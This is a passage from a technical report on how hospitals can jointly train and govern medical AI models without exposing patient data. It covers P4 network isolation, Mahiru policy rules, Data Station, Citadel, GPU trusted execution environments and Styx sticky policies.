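Each switch drops any packet that matches no rule. Either hospital can cut the connection by deleting its own rules. The packet's port number carries the ID, so each machine has about 64,000 possible IDs.

The group tested the prototype with two servers on a local network. Setting up one connection took about 2.7 seconds, averaged over three runs. Creating a container accounted for about 1.8 seconds, attaching it to the switch for a little over half a second, and adding the rules for 0.11 seconds. When the researchers ran 10 to 50 other operations at the same time, creating containers slowed substantially, but the switch steps did not.

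A delay of 2.7 seconds hardly matters for a training run that lasts hours. It would irritate a doctor who sends one scan at a time, so a hospital would probably keep the connection open, and the switch would then apply the same rule to every query. The measurements also leave out the time needed to decide whether a request is allowed, because the prototype had no working policy check and assumed that every request complied with the agreements. The prototype did not encrypt traffic either.

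The group's security analysis covers attacks from a compromised container. Faking local addresses does not work, because every container has its own subnet. If the container fakes another's IP address, the switch does not forward its packets, because they match no rule. The compromised container can still flood any container it is allowed to contact, though the switch could be programmed to detect this. Traffic from a container to its own host machine bypasses the switch, so the switch can't stop a container from flooding its host.

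### What a switch can detect

A switch can also keep records. *Tracking container network connections in a Digital Data Marketplace with P4* (Shakeri, Veen and Grosso, 2022) assigns each connection ID to one combination of dataset, requesting machine and software. An administrator can then see from the switch's counters how many times a program accessed a dataset, rather than just raw traffic between numbered machines.

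The researchers tried this on traffic that imitates federated learning, where a connection carries a burst of model updates, goes idle while each side computes, and then carries another burst of about the same size. They sent equal amounts of data every five seconds and had the switch record the longest gap. It measured gaps of 4.6 to 4.7 seconds and nearly identical bursts. A hospital could compare such a pattern with what the approved software normally produces, and investigate if the bursts doubled in size. Because the traffic was artificial, the test doesn't show how regular the traffic from real training is or how many false alarms a hospital would get.

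A dishonest program could also match the expected traffic pattern. If each round normally sends 100 megabytes of weights, the program could send 100 megabytes of patient records instead. Malicious queries are even harder to detect. A scan designed to reveal whether someone was in the training data can be exactly the same size as a real patient's scan, so a rule that permits one also permits the other. Limits on outbound traffic can slow the theft of a large file, but they don't help the partners tell a legitimate query from an attack.

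Another Amsterdam study, *Adaptive Services Function Chain Orchestration For Digital Health Twin Use Cases* (Alsayed Kassem, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), came from work with hospitals in the Enabling Personalized Interventions (EPI) project. It distinguishes three uses of a health network: access to patient records, live data from wearable devices, and model sharing, in which a research centre coordinates federated learning across hospitals. The system connects the research centre's machines to the network only for model sharing. For all three uses, a firewall filters traffic entering a hospital and an encryption function protects traffic leaving it.

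The system starts these functions automatically and decides where to run them. In tests with 1 to 50 simulated clients, a simple method that picks the first suitable location eventually overloaded the firewall. In the patient-records case, the added delay rose from 2.21 milliseconds with 30 clients to 5.32 with 40. A method based on reinforcement learning reduced the delay with 40 clients to 1.26 milliseconds. The simple method also caused overload in the model-sharing case, but the researchers consider the delay tolerable there because nobody is waiting for an instant answer.

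The assumed traffic for model sharing was 100 to 200 kilobytes per second. At the upper rate, the 16-gigabyte language model from the previous section would take about 22 hours to transfer. The results are therefore more relevant to a small diagnostic model. Encryption also limits monitoring, since a switch between the hospital and the research centre can measure the amount of traffic but can't read its contents.

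### Mahiru: rules for a model that does not exist yet

*Mahiru* (Veen, Shakeri and Grosso, 2022) adds the missing policy layer. Each organisation runs a Mahiru site, normally on its own hardware, and stores its data, its software and its rules for both there. A user submits a workflow (a chain of processing steps) to their local site, which works out where each step may run. The chosen sites check the rules themselves before they start, and again whenever they exchange an intermediate result. A central registry lists the participants but holds no data or rules.

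These four kinds of rule matter most:

| Rule | Written by | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| MayAccess(asset, site) | Owner of the asset | The asset may be present at the site; if it is software, it may run there |
| MayUse(asset, party, conditions) | Owner of the asset | The party may take the asset out of Mahiru and use it under the stated conditions |
| ResultOfDataIn(data, software, output, collection) | Owner of the data | When this software processes this data, the output belongs to this collection |
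| ResultOfComputeIn(data, software, output, collection) | Owner of the software | The same, from the software owner's side |

The last two are needed because the partners have to agree on who may hold the model before they train it, when there is no model to attach permissions to. Owners therefore attach permissions to a collection, which is a named group of assets, and declare in advance which outputs will belong to it. Each owner signs its rules cryptographically, so nobody else can write them on its behalf. Mahiru has no rules that forbid anything, because anything the owners have not permitted is forbidden by default.

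For an original asset such as a set of scans, a site needs a MayAccess rule that covers the asset, or a collection containing it. For an output, Mahiru has to combine the wishes of several owners. Let P(r) stand for all the conditions on an asset r. Each condition is a set of collections, and a site meets it if it has access to at least one of them:

Site s may hold r if, for every set C in P(r), s may access at least one c in C.

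An original asset a carries just one condition, access to a itself, so P(a) = {{a}}. Now suppose that software p processes a group of inputs I and produces the output r, which the workflow calls n. Mahiru takes every condition on every input and looks for rules that carry it over to the output:

P_D(r) = { {c′ : a rule ResultOfDataIn(c, p, n, c′) exists for some c in C} : C in P(i), i in I }

P_C(r) = { {c′ : a rule ResultOfComputeIn(c, p, n, c′) exists for some c in C} : C in P(i), i in I }

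P(r) = P_D(r) ∪ P_C(r)

Each condition on an input produces one condition from the data side and one from the software side, and a site must meet all of them to hold the output.

### Two hospitals and a software firm train a model

Suppose hospitals A and B pool their scans at the computing centre and train a model with a program called Train, which belongs to firm C. The three owners write these rules:

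- **A:** ResultOfDataIn(A-scans, Train, model, A-models)
- **B:** ResultOfDataIn(B-scans, Train, model, B-models)
- **C:** ResultOfComputeIn(any data, Train, model, C-models)

The inputs carry the conditions {A-scans} and {B-scans}. On the data side, A's rule converts {A-scans} into {A-models}, and B's rule converts {B-scans} into {B-models}. On the software side, C's rule converts both into {C-models}. A set contains no duplicates, so the result is

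P(model) = { {A-models}, {B-models}, {C-models} }.

A site may hold the model only if A, B and C have each granted it access to their own collection. Suppose they have written the following MayAccess rules:

| Site | A-models | B-models | C-models | May it hold the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing centre | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
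| Firm C | No | No | Yes | No |

Hospital B can't fetch the model, even though it supplied half the data, because Hospital A hasn't agreed. A site needs permission for every input and output of a step it runs, so the computing centre also needs access to both sets of scans and to Train before it can run the training. To move the finished model from Mahiru to an ordinary server, the centre also needs MayUse rules from all three owners.

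The hospitals might prefer federated learning, so that their scans stay on their own sites. Mahiru can express this with the same rules, as a workflow that alternates Train with a second program, Merge. But A would then have to drop its restriction on B, since each hospital needs the merged model for the next round. Mahiru can't avoid this, but it does require A to agree to the change explicitly.

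### Adding a fine-tuning step

Now suppose hospital B wants to adapt the model to scans from a new machine, using a program called FineTune from another firm, D. The computing centre adds this as a second step in the workflow, after Train. B, C and D all approve and write rules for FineTune, but hospital A writes none.

Mahiru again takes each condition on the inputs and looks for a matching rule:

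| Condition on an input | ResultOfDataIn rule for FineTune | Condition on the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| {A-models} | None | { } |
| {B-models} | B assigns the output to B-tuned | {B-tuned} |
| {C-models} | C assigns the output to C-tuned | {C-tuned} |
| {B-new-scans} | B assigns the output to B-tuned | {B-tuned} |

D's ResultOfComputeIn rule adds {D-tuned}, which gives

P(tuned model) = { { }, {B-tuned}, {C-tuned}, {D-tuned} }.

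A site can run the step only if it has access to at least one collection in every set. The empty set contains no collections, so no site in the marketplace qualifies, not even hospital A's own. Mahiru therefore cannot run the step anywhere, although A never prohibited it and may not know that FineTune exists.

If A changes its mind, it can write ResultOfDataIn(A-models, FineTune, tuned model, A-tuned) and give the computing centre access to A-tuned. The job can then run at the centre, provided the other owners have also granted access to their collections. Hospital B's own site also needs access to A-tuned, C-tuned and D-tuned to fetch the result. If the owners grant that, B gets its fine-tuned model without holding the original model's weights. Nobody can process the result again unless A writes further rules for A-tuned, so each new derived model needs new consent.

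This could become tedious for a hospital that receives many such requests. Mahiru lets an owner delegate the decision, for example to an auditor who inspects programs and adds those they approve to a category named in the owner's rules. An owner can also use a wildcard to permit any software, which is convenient. However, a wildcard on A-models would have permitted FineTune without A noticing.

The federated version has a less obvious gap. For training to continue over several rounds, A has to let Train process its own earlier results. Hospital B could then fine-tune the model by running a few extra rounds of Train on its new scans alone. A's existing rules would permit this because Mahiru identifies the program but not the purpose for which somebody runs it.

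### Where enforcement stops

Queries partly fit the same scheme. A query is a step in which a prediction program processes the model and a scan, so each owner can permit or block it with a ResultOfDataIn rule. But the rules do not limit the number of queries or test whether a scan comes from a real patient. The prototype described in 2022 also accepted only assets that a site's administrator had stored beforehand, so a doctor could not attach a scan to a request.

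Mahiru does not enforce MayUse conditions by technical means. An owner can write "for non-commercial research only", but this serves as a reminder or a licence term. Once hospital B has legitimately taken a model out of Mahiru, the system cannot stop it from selling the model or putting it back under B's own name with more permissive rules.

The system still relies on each site's administrator to be honest. Veen and colleagues decided that participants should keep full control of their own machines, so they did not require remote attestation, though partners may add it. A MayAccess rule for the computing centre in effect means trusting the people who run it. *Complementing Organizational Security in Data Ecosystems with Technical Guarantees* argues that on data-sharing platforms generally, policy-enforcing software can't reliably stop a malicious insider, even when combined with certification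 and vetted staff. It proposes enforcing the policies inside trusted execution environments (TEEs).

Withdrawing a permission takes time because each site works from its own copy of everyone's rules, which it can use until the copy expires. Suppose A has set copies to last 24 hours, and the computing centre updates its copy of A's rules at nine in the morning. If A withdraws access to the model at five past nine, the centre's software can go on granting it until nine the next day. A could shorten the period to a few minutes, but this would increase traffic and the load on its server. It would also not help if somebody at the centre had already made a private copy of the model.

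Finally, because every rule is a permission, owners cannot express duties, such as requiring a hospital to delete its copy after the last training round. Veen and colleagues accept this limit because more expressive policy languages make it harder to predict what happens when several organisations' rules combine. That is probably a sensible choice for partners who have to agree on the rules and work under them, but they need a contract to cover whatever the rules can't express.

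### What has been built since

Most of this remains research software. The public code repository for SecConNet's *Mahiru* describes the system as a proof of concept. In 2022 Mahiru had no permanent storage or user interface, users could not yet sign their workflows, and its designers had not fully demonstrated that it would scale. *SecConNet Smart and secure container networks for trusted big data sharing* (2024), a doctoral thesis that brings together the work on overlays and P4, still describes turning high-level agreements into working infrastructure as a big challenge.

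The most active successor for health data is Brane, a system from the EPI project that sends containerised programs to hospitals and returns permitted results. Hospitals can refuse any transfer the central coordinator requests. They write their rules in eFLINT, a formal language for policies, and the system can insert firewalls and similar network functions where needed. It also reveals less of these rules than Mahiru, which copies them to other sites. *JustAct* (2025), which uses Brane as its case study, describes an interface through which each hospital controls how much its decisions reveal about its private policy. Alsayed Kassem, Allaart and colleagues (2024) applied a proof of concept of the EPI system to one health use case.

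Writing the rules is itself difficult, because compliance officers rarely know formal logic. Kokash, Belloum and Grosso (2026), in *Compliance Management for Federated Data Processing*, present a prototype called BraneHub, in which participants fill in questionnaires and a language model helps to draft the policies. This could save a lot of work, but the hospitals would need to check the drafts carefully, because in a system like Mahiru a rule that is too broad can let a model out, while a missing rule only blocks a job.

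Deployment has gone furthest with ordinary data. The Amsterdam Data Exchange (AMdEX), whose partners include the university, began with a live project that gave residents, businesses and journalists access to sensor readings from the Marineterrein, a site in Amsterdam (Computer Weekly, *Netherlands' AMdEX seeks to democratise the internet*). AMdEX (2024) later published a general architecture for such exchanges. According to iSHARE's *Dutch DMI ecosystem sets the standard for safe and trusted data sharing* (2025), more than 120 public and private partners, again including the university, have developed an exchange for city data called PDX.

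Industry has adopted a related approach, in which each organisation keeps its data and sets its own conditions. *Institutionalizing Trust in Data Exchange* (2026) describes Catena-X, a network for the car industry in which companies exchange data directly through connectors, programs that negotiate conditions of use and enforce them as policies. In February 2026, TNO's *New blueprint helps organisations share data reliably* (2026) announced a step-by-step guide and a set of tools for building such networks in Europe. Neither project is known to give every transaction its own container network, or to apply the owners' conditions to a model trained on their data.

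## Data Station and Citadel: pooled computation without handing over data or model

Mahiru still requires the hospitals to trust the people who run the computing centre. Data Station and Citadel, two earlier research systems, remove much of the need for that trust by running the joint computation inside trusted execution environments (TEEs). Data Station hides the partners' data from one another and from the host. Citadel also hides the model, and part of the training code, from the organisations that supply the data.

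Hynes, Cheng and Song (2018), in *Efficient Deep Learning on Multi-Source Private Data*, had already trained image classifiers on pooled data inside a single TEE, adding noise for differential privacy. For one classifier, a pass through the training data took 6.68 minutes, against 6.12 without protection, but accuracy fell from 89.5% to 84.4%. The party that commissioned the training could then query the finished model without limit. Data Station gives the data owners more control over queries to the finished model.

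### Data Station: owners deposit data, users send programs

*Data Station* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes a data escrow, an intermediary that stores several owners' data and runs other people's programs on it but releases nothing without the owners' consent.

An owner sets a policy by specifying a person, a function (a program registered with the escrow) and a piece of data. For example, the policy (visiting researcher, Predict, A-scans) lets the researcher run a prediction program on hospital A's scans, but not a download program. An ordinary read permission on the file would allow both.

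Each piece of data is also in one of three modes:

- **Sealed:** no function can use the data, or detect that it exists, unless a policy permits it.
- **Enclave:** functions may process the data, but the results stay inside until the owner agrees to release them. Despite the name, this mode has nothing to do with hardware enclaves.
- **Open:** a policy allows a particular person to receive results based on the data.

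Suppose the three hospitals deposit their scans in enclave mode, and the visiting researcher calls a function that trains a model on whatever suitable scans it finds:

1. The call goes to the gatekeeper, the system's enforcement point. It looks up which data the function may use, which here means anything in enclave mode and anything that a policy opens to this researcher and this function.
2. The gatekeeper starts the function in an isolated container that can see only those files.
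3. A component called the interceptor sits between the function and the storage. It decrypts files as the function reads them, encrypts whatever the function writes, and records which files the function actually opened.
4. If the result depends only on data that the owners' policies already cover, the gatekeeper sends it to the researcher. Otherwise it holds the result in a staging zone and asks the owners for permission.

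If the function asks for files by name, the gatekeeper applies a stricter check and blocks access to any file without a matching policy. In both cases the researcher submits a request and receives a result without handling any scans.

Like Mahiru, Data Station must decide who may use a model trained on several owners' data. It does this partly with a graph of which functions depend on which. In the paper's example, a search function needs an index, so an owner who permits the search also permits the program that builds the index. Similarly, a hospital that permits Predict would also permit the Train function it depends on. Owners therefore write far fewer rules than in Mahiru, where each step needs its own, but a hospital could easily permit functions without realising it.

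The gatekeeper checks what a function reads but not what its output contains. If a hospital permits a function that returns a trained model, any patient records the model has memorised will leave the escrow with it. The hospitals would have to vet each function and run the attack tests that research enclaves use before releasing a model.

### Keeping the host out, and keeping a log

These steps protect the data from users but not from the host. That may be enough inside a single company, and Data Station has a "full-trust" mode for such cases. In its "near-zero-trust" mode, the whole system runs in a virtual machine with memory encrypted by an AMD processor. Owners hand over the keys to their data only after remote attestation.

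The system keeps those keys only in encrypted memory, so a restart erases them, and the system can't resume until every participant sends its key again. One hospital could therefore keep the service offline after a restart by withholding its key, which the partners might see as a safeguard or a nuisance.

The audit log records every attempt to run a function on a piece of data, whether a policy matched, and every result that left the escrow. An owner can use it to trace which data contributed to a model. Each owner can read only the entries that involve its own data, and an outside auditor can read the log only if every participant signs a contract allowing it. The log is encrypted on disk, so the host can't read it, but an attacker who controls the machine could damage it by overwriting parts with random bytes.

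Xia and colleagues tested the near-zero-trust mode with eight parties on three tasks: predicting income from census-style records, classifying small photographs, and detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. In the X-ray task, each party contributed 3,810 images. The researchers describe the slowdown compared with unprotected central training as minimal on all three tasks. On the X-rays, Data Station took about 4 hours, while federated learning took about 11 to reach a similar accuracy. Most of that gap comes from having all the data in one place, an arrangement some hospitals' lawyers would object to.

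Checking policies added little delay. With half a million policies, covering 5,000 pieces of data and 100 functions, Data Station took about 12 seconds to find the permitted data. The more serious limits were that it ran on one machine and that its protected mode couldn't use graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computation in training large models.

### Citadel: the model stays hidden too

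Data Station's policies belong to the data owners. Its design describes no comparable way for the software firm in the hospital example to control a model trained with its code. *Citadel* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2021) starts from the firm's side of the problem. Hospitals want to inspect a program before they let it read their scans inside a TEE, but the firm may regard its training method as a trade secret, and showing them the code would reveal it.

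Citadel splits the code in two. The part that reads the data is open to the hospitals, and the part that updates the model stays private. The two parts run in separate hardware enclaves on a rented cloud, using Intel's SGX technology:

- **Training enclaves.** Each hospital has its own, which computes updates from that hospital's scans. The hospital and the firm both check it by remote attestation. The code contains placeholders for the weights and training settings, and the system fills them in only after the check, so the hospital never sees the real values.
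- **The aggregator enclave.** There is one, and it runs the firm's private code. It combines the updates and produces the next version of the model. Only the firm attests it.
- **The administrative enclave.** This schedules the work and generates the masks described below. Its code is public, and all parties attest it.

A separate service, which also runs in an enclave, holds everyone's keys and carries out the attestations, so that each hospital doesn't have to check every enclave itself.

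The hospitals can't see what the aggregator does with their updates, and an update can reveal a good deal about the records behind it. Citadel therefore hides each hospital's update with a mask, a random number that the training enclave adds before sending. The administrative enclave chooses the masks so that they sum to zero. Suppose the updates to one weight, scaled to whole numbers, are 4, 7 and 1:

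| Hospital | Update | Mask | What the aggregator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 50 | 54 |
| B | 7 | −20 | −13 |
| C | 1 | −30 | −29 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The aggregator gets the correct total of 12, but it learns nothing useful about hospital A's 4 from the 54 it receives. In practice every weight has its own mask, so each hospital's set of masks is as large as the model. The administrative enclave generates the masks before training starts and stores them encrypted, so this work doesn't slow each round.

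Citadel also offers a version without masks. The training enclaves, whose code the hospitals have inspected, add up the updates among themselves in a tree, and only the final sum goes to the aggregator. With 32 training enclaves, this shortened a round by 11% to 36%, depending on the model.

### What Citadel cost, and how large a model it could hold

Zhang and colleagues trained four models on Microsoft's Azure cloud with 4 to 32 training enclaves, splitting public datasets to stand in for separate owners. They compared each run with the same code outside SGX:

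| Model | Task | Number of weights | Slowdown, 4 enclaves | Slowdown, 32 enclaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpamNet | Spam messages | 9,600 | 1.21× | 1.19× |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 887,500 | 1.15× | 1.15× |
| AlexNetS | Diabetic eye disease | 1.25 million | 1.22× | 1.24× |
| AlexNetL | The same, with larger images | 15.9 million | 1.09× | 1.73× |

These figures are for runs with masks. Memory limits affect the largest model most. Each machine had only 112 megabytes of fast protected memory, and anything beyond that has to move in and out of ordinary memory in encrypted form. At four bytes per weight, AlexNetL takes up about 64 megabytes, so the model and a single update already exceed the limit. With the work spread over 32 enclaves, Citadel processed data 4.7 to 19.6 times as fast as a single enclave did.

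Citadel could not train a model too big for one enclave, and in 2021 GPUs had no TEE support. It might have been able to train the hospitals' cancer detector if the detector was small. The 16-gigabyte language model from earlier sections is more than 140 times the size of the protected memory on one of these machines.

### Whom the partners still trust, and who gets the model

| | Data Station, near-zero-trust mode | Citadel |
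|---|---|---|
| Data owners trust | AMD, the software on the machine, and every function they permit | Intel, the code they have inspected, and the model owner not to design a model that stores records |
| The author of the model or code trusts | AMD and the software on the machine | Intel and the public parts of the code |
| The cloud operator can still | Stop the service or damage stored files | Stop the service |
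| After training | The model stays in the escrow, and owners' policies decide who may query it | The model owner has it and decides who may query it |

Both designs assume that nobody breaks the TEE hardware itself.

In the Data Station experiments, the eight parties could query the joint model but not see one another's data. An owner can withdraw a user's permission by changing a policy, and the change takes effect quickly because the model has never left the station. This is similar to the three hospitals' agreement in the first section, under which the software firm may not hold the weights.

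Citadel suits a different arrangement, in which the firm owns the model and charges the hospitals for queries. The hospitals never receive a copy, so they can't leak one. But once training ends, they have no technical control over what the firm does with a model trained on their patients' data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a firm could design a model to memorise its training data, and that Citadel doesn't stop the firm from running membership inference attacks. They suggest moving the finished model straight into another enclave, so that the firm never sees the weights, or having a neutral body inspect the model. Neither measure specifies which queries or further training the hospitals would allow, so they would also need rules that stay with the model.

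Chen, Dethise and colleagues (2024) say in *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* that Citadel does not protect against collusion, and they seem to be right. Zhang and colleagues argue that a firm colluding with a dishonest hospital would need to run extra code in the enclaves, which the other hospitals would notice when they inspected it. But if hospitals A and C give the firm their scans, the firm can use its model to compute their updates, 4 and 1, on its own machines. It can then subtract them from the total of 12 to get hospital B's update, 7, without running any extra code in the enclaves.

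### Citadel++: noise in the masks and a sandbox for the code

Chen and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Citadel, built a successor, Citadel++. Its masks sum to random noise instead of zero. If hospital C's mask in the example were −29 instead of −30, the total would be 13, and the colluders would calculate 8 for hospital B instead of 7. They don't know the noise, so they can't correct for it. The noise is large enough to give differential privacy, and the protection carries over to the finished model. The administrative component stops training once the training has used up the agreed privacy budget.

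With Citadel++, hospitals also don't need to read the firm's code. The system runs the code that handles data in a sandbox with no network access except to the trusted program that started it. Each round begins with a new process and a clean file system, so the code can't collect records from one round to the next. The service that hands out decryption keys discards them afterwards, so the firm can't run a second training session on the same scans without asking.

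The system uses TEEs that protect a whole virtual machine, and it can use NVIDIA's H100, a GPU with its own TEE. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer language model, with four components standing in for data owners. They chose fine-tuning because training larger models from scratch with this much noise makes them too inaccurate, even on faster hardware. The sandbox added 3.6% to the time for a round at one batch size. The H100 computed updates in 93.9% less time than an ordinary processor.

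### Training large models inside GPU TEEs

A model with tens of billions of weights needs several GPUs, which exchange data constantly during training. Inside a TEE, they have to encrypt everything they exchange. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated the resulting slowdown in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for this, so they wrote their own encryption software for the GPUs. Training GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019, on four GPUs became 41.6 times slower.

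Most of the slowdown came from the number of messages. The GPUs synchronised 142 times in each training step. Each synchronisation among n GPUs requires 4 × (n − 1) rounds of encryption or decryption per GPU, so with four GPUs, each GPU performs 4 × 3 × 142 = 1,704 rounds per training step. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced the slowdown to about threefold.

Protection slows training far less on newer hardware. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested a machine with eight B200 GPUs, which encrypt the links between them. Training a 41-billion-weight model took 13% longer with protection than without it. A model of about 43 billion weights that uses only part of its network for each input took 11% longer. Using a less precise number format, which normally saves memory and time, increased the first model's slowdown to 24%.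 The benchmark did not cover whether the protection resists attack. Still, the larger of Citadel's two eye-disease models had 15.9 million weights, so the size of model that partners can practically train in a TEE has grown more than 2,500-fold in five years.

This helps a design like Data Station more than one like Citadel. An escrow can put all the scans and all eight GPUs in one protected machine. Citadel gives each hospital a separate enclave, so large models would need several machines. Asad and Grunseid note that the protected mode blocks direct transfers between GPUs in different machines. The data has to take a slower route through the main processors. Larger models also need larger masks, and with 41 billion weights at two bytes each, every hospital would need 82 gigabytes of them per round. Partners could avoid most of this by training only a small adapter, as Chen and colleagues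 did with RoBERTa-base.

NVIDIA's next system moves the boundary from one machine to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, announced at the CES 2026 trade show, encrypts all the links among its 72 GPUs and 36 main processors. NVIDIA says the chips are in full production. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises nearly the speed of unencrypted hardware, but the B200 results suggest that the slowdown will depend on how much time the GPUs spend exchanging data.

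The slowdown for queries inside a TEE, under 7% in the figures given earlier, depends heavily on the set-up. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured 11.5% to 20.2% fewer answers per second on a single H100 with many users at once. On the B200s, Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 1% to 3% with well-configured software, but 30% to 40% with some standard packages as shipped. Much of the larger loss arose because the software left the GPU idle while waiting for encrypted copies, and a patch removed nearly all of it on a single GPU.

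## Styx: policies that stay attached to a model when it is queried or fine-tuned

A sticky policy is packaged with the encrypted asset it governs, so the two stay together. Such a policy could give the hospitals the lasting control over a finished model that Citadel does not provide. Researchers proposed sticky policies in the early 2000s to help companies keep privacy promises to their customers. *Styx* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies them to jointly trained AI models and checks them inside a TEE.

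Access policies have always been hard to enforce. Many earlier schemes encrypt data so that only people with certain attributes can decrypt it, but those people can then do what they like with the data and anything they make from it. Other schemes send each request to a central authority, which reads the attached policy and decides whether to allow it. *Beyond Centralized Policy Decision Points* (Nazir, Rehmani and colleagues, 2026) points out that this authority is a single point of failure, and that an attacker who takes it over can undermine every decision.

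### The scenario

Zhao and colleagues start from a case much like this report's running example. Several hospitals want to train a cancer classifier together, and each divides its diagnostic records into two groups. It will contribute the less sensitive records to a shared base model, provided that nobody sees them and no hospital receives the weights. It wants to fine-tune the base model on the more sensitive records for its own use, but won't let them into any model that other hospitals can query. Other hospitals have no records for the base model and pay to query or fine-tune it. Still others have no records at all and pay to query the base model or another hospital's fine-tuned version.

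Zhao and colleagues think that some leakage of patient information through queries may be unavoidable, so they aim only to limit it.

### What the package contains

Styx stores both records and models in encrypted packages, which the paper calls policy-attached data:

| Part | Encrypted? | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Label | No | An ID, the address of the service that holds the key, and the encryption method |
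| Data | Yes | Patient records or model weights |
| Attributes | Yes | Facts needed for the policy check, such as the number of records |
| Policy | Yes | Constraints on inputs, programs and outputs |

The three kinds of constraint do different jobs:

- **Input constraints** set conditions on the data a program wants to read. For example, a hospital can limit its share of the training data. For a model, they can also limit who uses it and how often.
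- **Program constraints** list the programs that may use the data, usually by hash, a fingerprint of the program's code.
- **Output constraints** set conditions on what the program produces, including the policy and owner the result must have.

Output constraints let a hospital agree to training and still limit what happens to the model. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026), on AI in the creative industries, argues that consent to training is separate from control over the model, because someone can consent without gaining any say over who later adapts, deploys or withdraws the model.

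Each package has one custodian, who holds its key. A hospital is the custodian of its own records. In the paper's example, D, a joint entity formed by hospitals A, B and C, is the custodian of the shared model. Custodians aren't always online, so they can leave keys with a key delegator, a service in its own TEE that releases a key only to software it has attested.

### Why the program runs in a sandbox

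The program that reads the records may belong to a partner with a motive to copy them. Zhao and colleagues considered three ways to deal with this risk.

The hospitals could inspect each program and approve it by hash, but they would have to agree on the exact program. Any bug in it could expose the records, and a firm might refuse to show the hospitals its proprietary code.

Alternatively, the policy could list every permitted operation, and the program would be a script that combines them. This may work for standard training methods, but the operations in general-purpose software are difficult to list, and complicated ones take a lot of work to verify.

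Styx instead runs the program in a sandbox. Trusted software inside the TEE, called the middleware, controls everything that enters or leaves the program. The program can perform any computation, but it can read data only after an input check and write results only after an output check. The hospitals inspect the middleware, which contains no trade secrets, and don't have to inspect every program that runs on it.

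The prototype uses Intel's SGX enclaves and WebAssembly, a portable code format. A WebAssembly program has its own memory and can reach the outside only through functions the surrounding software provides. The policy engine, a module that interprets the policies and returns yes or no, runs in the same kind of sandbox. It can read the data and the policies but cannot send anything out.

### One training run

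In the paper's worked example, hospital A has 100 records and caps its share of the training data at 60%. B has 50 records and a cap of 30%, and C has 50 records and a cap of 40%. All three require the same approved training program and a model whose custodian is D. A run goes as follows:

1. Each hospital uses a packaging program in a TEE. This counts the records, encrypts them with a new random key and returns the key to the hospital, which passes it to a key delegator.
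2. The training program starts in its sandbox and lists the packages it wants to read. The middleware groups them into one dataset.
3. The middleware finds the key delegator's address on each package and requests the key. The delegator and the middleware attest each other, and the delegator sends the key over an encrypted channel.
4. The middleware decrypts the packages but doesn't yet give the program access. The policy engine compares the program's hash with the approved one and calculates the shares. A has 50% of the records, and B and C have 25% each, so every package passes.
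5. The program reads the records and trains the model.
6. The program submits the model with a proposed policy and custodian. The policy engine compares these with the output constraints of all three hospitals. If the program names A as the custodian, the middleware refuses to release the model.
7. The middleware encrypts the model and its policy in a new package and sends the new key to D.

If the program loads only the packages from A and B, their shares rise to 66.7% and 33.3%. Both exceed their caps, so the program can't read either package. The check has to cover the whole dataset because B's share depends on who else takes part. A modified training program would also fail at step 4, because its hash would be different.

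In this example, the output check compares only the custodian, so the hospitals rely on the approved training program to attach the right policy to the model. A more cautious hospital could also use its output constraints to list the rules it expects.

### Caps, minimum shares and votes

Zhao and colleagues also mention a hospital that wants to supply no more than 20% of the data, and another that demands more than 50% so that it can have a larger quota of queries. Suppose these are hospitals C and A in the running example, which have 1,000 and 6,000 scans:

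| Hospital | Rule | Share as planned | Share if B adds 4,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (6,000 scans) | More than 50% | 60%: passes | 42.9%: fails |
| B (3,000 scans) | None | 30% | 50% |
| C (1,000 scans) | At most 20% | 10%: passes | 7.1%: passes |

The planned combination can go ahead. With B's extra scans, the middleware blocks training for everyone, even though A and C have changed nothing.

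Some rules can't be satisfied together. Two hospitals can't both supply more than half the data, and if every hospital sets a cap, the caps must add up to at least 100%. A diagram in the published version by Zhao and colleagues shows caps of 30%, 30% and 40%. These add up to 100%, so training could run only if the hospitals supplied data in exactly those proportions.

Shares can also determine who may change the model's policy, for example to let paying outsiders query it. The policy could permit a change if the hospitals that agree to it hold a combined share of at least T. A hospital with share s can then make changes alone if s ≥ T, and can block any change if 1 − s < T.

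If T is 70% in the running example, A can change the policy with either B or C, but B and C cannot change it without A because together they have only 40%. If T were 60%, A could change the policy alone. C could block a change only if T were above 90%. A hospital that caps its share, perhaps to protect its patients' privacy, also limits its vote.

Counting records is a crude way to measure contributions, since a hospital could raise its share with duplicates or uninformative scans. Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025), in *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning*, measure how much information each party's data adds. They build on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what a party adds to every possible group of the others. A duplicate scan would probably add little to a hospital's share by this measure. But partners would have to agree on how to calculate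 it, whereas anyone can check a record count.

Another flaw in the published algorithm is that it compares the cap with each package's share, not each hospital's total, so a hospital that splits its records into several packages can exceed its own cap unnoticed. In the tests described below, three hospitals each supplied three equal packages. The algorithm would calculate a share of 11% for each package, although each hospital's real share was 33%. Adding up each custodian's packages first would fix this.

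### Who controls the joint custodian

Everything after training depends on D, which holds the model's key. Whoever controls D could therefore decrypt the weights without any policy check. Zhao and colleagues say that the hospitals control D jointly, but don't explain how they would hold the key or count votes. The published algorithms include no procedure for changing a policy. In the speed tests, hospital A was the sole custodian of the finished model.

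The hospitals could split the key so that no single hospital can reconstruct it, or run D as a service in a TEE that all three have attested. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) uses the term "shared model governance" for arrangements in which nobody can train or run a model without every party's agreement, and describes using TEEs for this as hypothetical. Styx is now a working prototype of much of this, but it still lacks a joint custodian.

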